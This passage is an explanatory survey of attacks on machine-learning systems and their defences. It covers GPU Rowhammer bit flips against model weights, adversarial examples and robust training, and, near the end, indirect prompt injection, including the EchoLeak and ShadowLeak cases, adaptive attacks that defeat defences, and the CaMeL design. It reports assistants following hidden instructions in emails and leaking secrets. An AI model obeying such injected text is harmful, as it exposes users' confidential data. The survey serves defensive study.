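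This effect is called Rowhammer. The attacking program never writes to the neighbouring row, so rules about where each program may write don't stop it. Researchers first found the effect in ordinary computer memory over a decade ago.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in a separate graphics card's memory by repeatedly opening nearby rows. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and flipping a bit took at least 12,300 openings of a nearby row within that time. The memory also has a defence that tracks up to 16 frequently opened rows in each bank (a block of memory with thousands of rows) and refreshes their neighbours early.

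The attack got past the defence by cycling through 24 rows, more than it could track. A bank allowed about 393,000 openings per refresh period, which gave each row

393,000 / 24 ≈ 16,400

That was barely enough. The researchers attacked four memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped. The same attack flipped no bits on an A100 data-centre card or a laptop RTX 3080.

To damage someone else's model, an attacker needs to run programs on the same card, which is possible when a cloud service lets several customers take turns using it. The attacker first looks for weak cells in the memory assigned to them, then releases the piece that contains one. In the experiment, the memory-management software immediately gave that piece to the victim's program, which loaded its model there.

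### What one bit can do

The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. Except for a few special cases, its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has e = 14, or 01110 in binary, and f = 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30:

before: 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5

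after: 2^(30 − 15) = 32,768

The weight is now 65,536 times as large. If a unit in the network adds up three inputs of 1, weighted 0.5, 0.8 and −0.3, its total jumps from 1 to 32,768.5, and the other two weights barely affect it. Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead would change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

Lin and colleagues tested four of their flips on five image classifiers that stored their weights in this format. Two of the flips were in the top exponent bit and two were in the fraction. They tried each flip on up to 50 different weights per model and reported the worst result. The table shows one flip of each kind.

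| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

These models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score about 0.1%. With this exponent flip, the attacker needed only eight of the 50 attempts to destroy over 99% of the models' accuracy on average. On models with 32-bit weights, none of the flips landed on the top exponent bit, and the damage was limited.

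Researchers had studied attacks that flip a model's bits before GPUHammer. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan used a progressive search to choose which bits to flip. The same year, Hong and colleagues simulated single flips and found that almost half of a model's weights had a bit that, if flipped, seriously reduced the model's accuracy. GPUHammer's contribution was to produce such flips physically, on the kind of hardware that runs these models.

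Operators would easily notice a fraud detector that suddenly performed no better than chance, so GPUHammer is mainly a way to disable a model. An attacker who wants a particular payment approved has to choose which bits to flip much more carefully. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips to insert backdoors, but they didn't attempt this.

### Error-correcting memory and its limits

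To defend against these attacks, NVIDIA mainly recommends switching on error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. ECC can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two, but not repair them. All eight of GPUHammer's flips were isolated single bits, so ECC would have corrected them. On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning tasks by 3% to 10%, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12%, and took up about 6.5% of the card's 48 GB of memory, or roughly 3 GB. That seems acceptable for a shared card, but systems with these cards leave ECC off by default.

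In 2026, researchers found ways to cause many more flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with four earlier ones on the same type of card, all without ECC. In the table, "privilege escalation" means that an ordinary user's program gains control of the whole machine.

| Attack on the RTX A6000 | Flips per GB | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of models |
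| GeForge | 18 | Privilege escalation |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Privilege escalation |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Privilege escalation |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Privilege escalation, even with ECC on |

The earlier attacks spent much of their time opening decoy rows to divert the memory's defence. GPUThor opens the rows next to its target far more often than it opens the decoys. GPUThor reports that the defence acts only about once in every 72 refresh intervals, which lets the attack use longer patterns that escape it.

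With this many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. The researchers ran GPUThor on an A6000 with ECC on and caused 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't repair, about one an hour. Each one crashed every program on the card and forced a reset. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the attack alone would keep the card out of service for almost a quarter of the time.

They also found one triple flip that ECC treated as a single-bit error. ECC flipped a fourth bit that had been correct, reported success, and let the program continue with four wrong bits. Attackers could also exploit double errors, because programs could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds before the card stopped them. The researchers used both kinds of error to take control of the machine.

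Privilege escalation matters more to a model's owner than the number of bit flips, because an attacker who controls the machine can write any weights they like or replace the code C that runs the model. This allows a much more subtle change than flipping bits in a few weak memory cells, which can only damage whichever weights are stored there.

In the GPUThor demonstration, the attacker was already running programs on the machine and spent about four days finding usable bits. The attack using double errors also required the IOMMU, a common memory protection, to be off, but the attack using a triple flip worked with it on. All four cards that proved vulnerable used GDDR6 memory and belonged to the same generation. The researchers caused no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with HBM, the memory in NVIDIA's largest data-centre GPUs.

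Administrators can watch the card's count of corrected errors, since a sudden rise may mean someone is hammering the memory. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and it would count GPUThor's triple flip as a successful correction.

### Checking parameters while the model runs

Suppose the bank verifies its detector's signature at 9:00 and loads the weights into the GPU. At 9:20 a bit flips in the GPU's memory, and the detector starts making bad decisions. If the bank checks the signature again at 9:30, the signature will still be valid, because the file on disk hasn't changed. Restarting the detector would reload the correct weights, but it would also erase the evidence of what had happened.

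To catch the flip, the bank has to check the parameters in the GPU's memory. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, that means reading 16 GB. On a card that reads 800 GB a second, one pass takes at least

16 / 800 = 0.02 seconds

A check every second would therefore use about 2% of the card's reading capacity, and a check every minute about 0.03%. Checking before every step would use far more. A language model that serves one user reads nearly all its weights to produce each token, so reading them all again for a check would roughly halve its speed.

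These figures are minimums, because they cover only the reading. Computing a cryptographic hash would take more time. Adding up the weights' bit patterns as whole numbers is quicker, and any single flip changes the sum. But two flips in opposite directions at the same bit position cancel out, so an attacker with many flips to choose from could get past this check. The bank also has to keep the correct hash or sum somewhere the attacker can't change it.

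Periodic checks also leave a gap. With one check a minute, the detector could process payments with a damaged weight for almost a minute. GPUThor's takeover through double errors took less than 10 milliseconds once the bits had flipped, so even a check every second would probably come too late. After the takeover, the attacker could also alter the checking program.

The bank could instead rerun a few old payments regularly and compare the results with recorded ones. This takes little work and would quickly expose damage like that in the GPUHammer experiment, but it would miss a backdoor. Researchers have also proposed adding "honeypot" neurons, decoys meant to attract an attacker's bit flips so that the defender can watch a small part of the model.

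### Hardware-protected execution

Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. These areas are called trusted execution environments, and *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes them as isolated and verifiable. "Verifiable" means that a remote customer can get evidence of which code is running inside. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company could use this evidence to confirm that the company is running the approved program, and could have that program check the model's signature as it loads.

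This protects against someone who controls the rented machine's operating system and tries to edit the weights directly. NVIDIA's version also makes Rowhammer harder, because it gives an entire GPU to one customer's protected virtual machine. According to the GPUHammer paper, this prevents one customer from using the attack on another, because their data never shares a memory bank. Another NVIDIA feature, which gives each customer separate memory channels on a shared card, does the same. The researchers didn't test whether a different Rowhammer attack could work under either arrangement.

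Not sharing a card with other customers isn't a complete defence. GPUThor defeated ECC on an unshared card, starting from an ordinary program on the customer's own machine. In the bank's case, the attack could start from a compromised software library that runs beside the detector. A protected environment also doesn't help if the model was harmful before it was loaded, because it runs a backdoored detector just as it would a clean one.

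Isolation controls which programs may access the memory, but Rowhammer changes bits without accessing them. To detect such a change, the memory must store a check value with each block of data and test it on every read, using a stronger check than today's ECC. The GPUThor paper lists this kind of memory as a possible defence, along with chips that count how often each row is opened, but notes that nobody has explored how much such hardware would slow a GPU down.

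## Small changes to inputs that cause wrong decisions

An attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by changing only its input, without touching the training data, code or parameters. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed every colour value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. People could see no difference, but GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, changed its answer.

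In the formula y = C(θ, x), only x has changed, so checks on the model's files and memory would find nothing wrong.

### The attacker's problem

Let t be the right answer for a picture x, and let δ be the list of changes that the attacker makes to it. The attacker tries to

maximise ℓ(C(θ, x + δ), t), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is, as in training, and ε is the largest change allowed to any one input value.

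A linear model shows why a small ε can be enough. Suppose a detector adds up 1,000 input values, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. A certain picture scores 3. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change takes 0.005 off the score, and together they take off

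1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5

The score drops from 3 to −2, and the detector no longer reports a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.16, so a tester who adds random noise to pictures would see nothing wrong.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, changing each input by up to ε can shift a linear model's score by as much as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. With 100,000 inputs, changes of 0.0001 can shift the score by 10 × m. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, the error rate of a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits were still readable.

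A deep network has no single list of weights for its inputs, but an attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on the loss. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every input by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of ℓ with respect to x)

*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger version that takes many small steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and limits each value's total change to ε. An attacker without the parameters can run the same procedure on a substitute model like the one described earlier.

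### Why deep networks have this weakness

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks behave much like the linear detector, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. The one-step attack is based on this assumption and works well. It made one network trained on handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of altered pictures.

But the assumption is wrong in detail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports from a direct test that networks are far from linear even very close to an input, and less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) also points out that linear classifiers don't always have the weakness. So the linear account explains how many tiny changes can add up, but it is an incomplete theory of deep networks, and it doesn't explain why a model should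 give weight to details that people can't see.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these details do help to predict the label. If t is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and f(x) is a measurable feature of a picture x, then the feature is useful if the average of t·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change allowed.

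Suppose the shape of the ears averages 0.6 on this measure and an attacker can lower it by 0.1, while a faint texture in the fur averages 0.2 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5. Both features help classify ordinary pictures, but under attack the texture averages −0.3 and points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the model learns to use both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set that would look mislabelled to a person. They altered a picture of a dog, for example, very slightly until an ordinary classifier called it a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole set and trained a new classifier on it. The new classifier still did well on ordinary, unaltered test pictures, so the tiny alterations must have contained real information about cats. In a second experiment, they filtered the training pictures to keep mainly the features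 that a robust model uses. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a much more robust classifier.

This is strong evidence that fragile features cause many adversarial examples. Such features also explain why an alteration made for one model often fools another, because models trained on similar data learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that there may be other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses "adversarial bugs" for examples that come from blind spots in one particular set of weights. Another explanation is geometric. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved for one artificial dataset that any model's error rate limits how far inputs can be, on average, from the nearest error. It is unknown whether the same is true of photographs.

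If Ilyas and colleagues are right, small changes to inputs can cause a model to make wrong decisions even when no one has tampered with its training data and the training procedure works perfectly.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training procedure. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

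minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of ℓ(C(θ, x + δ), t) over all |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above. At each training step, the program holds the parameters fixed and attacks the current pictures. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. With a ten-step attack, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation, because each attack step takes about as much as an ordinary update.

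For the linear detector, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst score an attacker can cause is

score − ε × (the sum of the sizes of all the weights)

or 3 − 0.01 × 500 = −2. Now suppose that 100 of the inputs contain most of the evidence and training sets the other 900 weights to zero. The score might fall from 3 to 2, but the attacker can now shift it by only 0.5, so the worst case is 1.5 and the detector still reports the stop sign. The price is that it ignores real evidence from 900 inputs, and it will misjudge some ordinary pictures that it used to get right.

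Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training, using the one-step attack. This training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise left the rate at 86% to 90%. The model's average confidence in its remaining errors was 81.4%, so withholding low-confidence answers would have let many of them through.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network at this scale, so the program trains against the worst change its attack finds. Someone with a better attack may find a worse change.

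### Results on a public leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The standard test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two versions of the step-by-step attack, one that looks for the nearest wrong answer, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A model gets credit for a picture only if all four attacks fail.

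The table gives the figures for ten classes as of 2 April 2026 and for 100 classes a day later.

| Pictures | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 10 classes | Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 10 classes | Best on the list, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 10 classes | A model with mathematically proven accuracy, 2020 | 44.73% | 32.64% |
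| 100 classes | Best on the list, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Models have improved since 2018, but this took a lot of data. The leading model trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, and an attacker can still make it misclassify about one in five pictures that it would otherwise get right. No model on the list comes close to meeting the formal definition of security, which covers every input.

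These scores are also upper limits, because a new attack can only lower them. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack alone, which would have put it first, but a tailored attack cut its score to 73.10%. Another defence fell from 18.50% to 7.40% in the same way. Four of the defences on the list score below 2%. By contrast, the 32.24% proven accuracy of the "proven" model in the table is a lower limit, which no future attack within 8/255 can reduce. However, that model has few uses because it gets more than half of ordinary pictures wrong.

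RobustBench's comparison with ordinary training understates how much accuracy robust models lose on clean pictures. The leading model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate on them than the undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models with the best ordinary classifier for these pictures, which is 99.50% accurate. The leading robust model makes about 12 times as many mistakes as that classifier, partly because the two use different kinds of network. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on these pictures and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

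Bunzel also found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench was from 2024, so the list may leave out better recent defences. Researchers were still using RobustBench as their reference in September, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on ε, the limit on the size of the input change. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network with adversarial training scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with 10% for guessing.

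### A guarantee from random noise

RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness, because these often make gradients harder to compute without making the model much more robust. The project's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, makes an exception for methods with a provable guarantee, such as randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues, 2019). Randomised smoothing also appeared above as a defence against backdoors.

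As in that defence, the operator runs the model on many noisy copies of the input, but takes the most common answer instead of an average. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

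R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

A change of length d moves the cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. The proof is based on the classifier most affected by this shift, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for this classifier, p_A can fall only to Φ(1.28 − d/σ) and p_B can rise only to Φ(−1.28 + d/σ). The two are equal at 50% when d = 0.64, and at smaller distances the original answer is still more probable. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for a network of any size.

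This length is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, whereas RobustBench limits the change to each value separately. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over them, each value can move by about 3/255 of its range, so this certificate would not cover an attack at 8/255.

The operator also has to estimate p_A by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.933, which limits R to about 0.75. With 10,000 copies the limit is about 1.6, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles the radius. More noise would also increase the radius, but noise with σ = 0.5 already makes a picture very grainy, and the classifier makes more mistakes on grainy pictures.

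### Stickers on a real stop sign

An attacker on a street can't change individual pixels in a car's camera image, so the attack has to be printed and work from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) tested such an attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, with shapes and positions calculated to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

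The classifier made that mistake in every photograph taken under laboratory conditions. The team then filmed the sign while driving towards it from about 75 metres away, at no more than about 30 kilometres an hour, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the video frames they checked. The researchers had full access to the model, which was a small classifier for American road signs. The experiment doesn't show how a complete car, with other sensors and a map, would have behaved.

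The stickers exceed both limits used so far because they change a few pixels by a large amount. If they cover a tenth of a picture with 3,072 values and change each covered value by half its range, the change has a length of about 8.8, nearly 14 times the certified radius of 0.64.

### Whether attackers use tiny changes

A common objection to the whole field is that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes invisible. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag, and the words that got spam past a filter in 2004 were also visible. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers mostly get past learned systems with simple tricks, and that security staff have given defences against adversarial examples low priority as a result.

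Resistance to tiny changes may not help a model much with larger, ordinary ones. The documentation on Ecosyste.ms includes a test with 1,000 pictures in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model got 74.4% of them right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog seems to be an unusually bad case, since adversarial training helps on average across the kinds of picture damage in that test set.

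On the other side, some attackers do need a person to accept the altered input. A pirate who uploads a song wants it to sound right to listeners and wrong to a copyright filter. Saadatpanah and colleagues made altered music of this kind by attacking their own detector, and it also fooled YouTube's system. The lookalike letters in Menisov and Lomako's experiments are another example, since a reader might not notice them. (Attackers can also give a language model plain instructions, which need not be hidden from anyone.)

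Tests with a small ε are useful even if attackers prefer larger changes. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so accuracy under the larger threat can't be higher than accuracy under the smaller one. If a road-sign model scores 74% at ε = 8/255, it can score at most 74% against any attacker who can make such changes. That figure doesn't predict how well the model would perform against stickers.

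### Before operation and during it

Before a system goes into use, its developer can choose a threat model, train against it and measure accuracy under attack on a test set. With randomised smoothing, the developer can also count the test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least, say, 0.5. These certificates apply only to the test pictures, and a car using the model will see different ones. The developer can only assume that the model will classify a similar share of those correctly with at least the same radius.

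Once the system is running, smoothing can produce a certificate for each new picture. If the certified radius is 0.64, an attacker who altered the picture by less than that has not changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, and a low radius can be a reason to hand the decision to a person or another sensor. Certification can be slow because the system has to classify many noisy copies of each picture. At one millisecond per copy, 100 copies take a tenth of a second and 10,000 take ten seconds, which is too long for a car approaching a junction.

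Other input checks are quicker but offer no such guarantee. Bunzel mentions programs that try to clean a picture before it reaches the model and detectors that flag suspicious pictures. Both have the same problem as adversarial training, because an attacker who knows about the check can look for a change that gets past it and still fools the model.

In the drive-by test, a car that took a majority vote over the frames would have accepted the false speed limit. But the classifier did not give the attacker's intended answer in about 15% of the frames, and a car could slow down when it detects that kind of disagreement. Checks that use information from outside the picture are harder to fool this way. For example, a car could compare the sign with a map. If the map shows a stop sign at that junction, the car would know to stop despite the stickers, although this won't work if the sign is newer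 than the map.

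## Instructions hidden in content that an assistant reads

An attacker can mislead a language model with an ordinary sentence, without calculating tiny changes to its input. Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against the intent of its operator or user. In indirect prompt injection, one of the deployment-stage attacks in NIST's taxonomy, the attacker puts the text in an email, web page or document that somebody else's assistant reads during a normal task.

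### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches an employee's work messages and documents to answer questions. On 11 June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Copilot that researchers at Aim Security had found and named EchoLeak. Microsoft describes the flaw in the official record, CVE-2025-32711, as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network (reproduced in GCVE, 2025).

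An attacker with no account at the company could exploit the flaw by emailing an employee, who didn't have to click on anything. If Copilot processed the email while answering a question, it could disclose information the attacker had no right to see. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, OneDrive files, Teams chats and SharePoint documents among the data at risk. Copilot could read whatever the employee could, so an attack on someone with wider access, such as a finance director, would have exposed more data.

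A failure of behavioural integrity had caused a loss of confidentiality. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both treated the attack as easy and as needing no account or action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counted a small effect on integrity and harm beyond the vulnerable component.

Nobody has reported a real attack that used the flaw. Microsoft said there had been none, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and the US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation in its entry of 14 June 2025. The security company Field Effect reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Customers did not have to install anything and could not have fixed the flaw themselves.

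Copilot already had several protections. *EchoLeak* (2025), an analysis of the case, lists a classifier that looked for injected instructions, a filter that removed some content, such as external links, from answers, and browser rules that blocked material from unapproved sites. The researchers' demonstration worked despite all three.

Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, called ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT Deep Research when it had access to a user's Gmail account. They reported success in all their repeated controlled tests, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The service's own computers sent out the data, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it on its network.

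### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

Because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, an assistant's software joins everything the model needs into one sequence:

input = operator's rules + user's request + retrieved text

The same parameters process all three parts. Developers can put markers around the retrieved text and train the model to treat whatever is between them as material to work on. But the markers are also tokens, and training only makes the model more likely to treat the marked text this way, so a sentence in the retrieved text can still affect the output in the same way as a sentence in the user's request.

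In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that this problem may never have a complete fix. In its example, a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

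Security engineers may recognise this from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing their name. A careless programmer pastes whatever the customer types into the command, so a customer who types a piece of SQL can change what the command does. The standard solution is a parameterised query:

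SELECT status FROM orders WHERE name = ?

The database works out the structure of the command first, then uses the customer's text only as a value for the question mark. Even if the text looks like a command, the database just searches for a customer with that name. No wording can get around this, because the database never interprets the text as SQL.

A language model has no equivalent of the question mark that keeps data separate from instructions in a database query. David C argues that detecting injections, training a model to prioritize instructions and marking the data all try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks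 operators of language models can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests it may not be a good use for a language model.

This argument concerns how current models work, and David C presents its conclusion as likely, not proven. Someone may yet design a model that separates instructions from data, but some requests would still be dangerous. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever their landlord's latest email requests, the user has deliberately turned data into instructions, and even perfect separation wouldn't show which of the email's requests were genuine.

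David C also warns that people don't always use a known solution. SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because many websites had launched without protection. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their software without planning for injection.

### Training and filtering

Developers can make a model less likely to obey injected text by training it on examples of injections, and operators can use a separate program to detect or remove suspicious text before the model reads it. Google has trained its Gemini models on such injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that a model trained on attacks that worked against its predecessor may still fail against new ones, because people can write only a limited range of examples by hand. Google therefore generated a much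 broader range of attacks for training.

Developers have often tested such defences on a fixed list of attacks, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

A less powerful attacker can also adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with an attacker who didn't know which defence was in use and could see only which attempts had worked. A language model used those results to write the next attempt. When PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, protected an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, it stopped every attack from a fixed list, but adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the result is better evidence of the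 limits of testing with a fixed list than of how vulnerable current assistants are.

Newer models resist injection better, but none is immune. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reported tests in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust defender. Argon resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested. The researchers also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, with the service's protections in place. Using the model GLM-5.3 as the attacker, they found successful injections for 6 of 80 test cases with 25 queries each.

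These results support training as a way to reduce risk, but not as the only defense. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts has to do more work and is easier to notice than one who needs a single email. But even if an operator blocks 99% of known injections, an attacker can keep rewriting a message until it gets through.

Filtering the output with ordinary code can work better if the code knows exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups by an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all leaked every secret the testers gave them. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a filter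 can recognise a known password far more easily than a paraphrased business plan, and Copilot's filter on answers didn't prevent EchoLeak.

### How CaMeL limits what an injection can do

The other response is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit what the surrounding system can then do. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that runs code one step at a time.

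Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
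send_email(to=address, text="Remember our meeting tomorrow")
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the email without showing it to the privileged model. In the second line, it passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value in the required form, here an email address. The interpreter stores the address too and moves on to the third line.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. The quarantined model reads the instruction and may try to follow it, but it can't send anything. The privileged model, which could plan such an action, never reads the instruction, so the plan has no line that forwards mail and the interpreter doesn't forward any.

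The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. The plan would then run as written but send the reminder to the attacker. An earlier two-model design, which Willison proposed in 2023, didn't prevent this.

CaMeL deals with this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The address came from the email, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the proposed action, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the action. In Willison's example, the policy lets the system send an email to a known address but requires the user's approval for an unknown one.

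The tags for permitted readers could also help with leaks like EchoLeak. If only employees may read an internal document, every summary made from it has the same restriction, and a policy can stop the system from sending that summary to anyone else. This works however the attacker words the injection, provided that the interpreter tracks the tags correctly and every route out of the system has a policy.

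CaMeL limits which actions are possible, but it doesn't establish that the information behind them is true. An attacker can still make the quarantined model produce a false summary, which the user may believe. And if the plan says to phone a manager when an email is urgent, a false claim of urgency can trigger the call.

### What the protection costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured how CaMeL affects the performance of newer models. Ilia Shumailov, a co-author, had also worked on CaMeL. In the systems tested, a central agent delegated parts of a task to specialised agents, and every agent had its own CaMeL protection. On 112 tasks from a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

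Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. For example, an agent might open an email about an invoice and find that the amount is in a separate file. An ordinary agent would open the file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for this. The planning model also needs to be told in advance what form each tool's output will take, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this to the tool descriptions.

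They measured security on a different set of tasks, with 949 attacked cases for each model and set-up. The last column of the table shows multi-CaMeL, a modified version that also protects messages between agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
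| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

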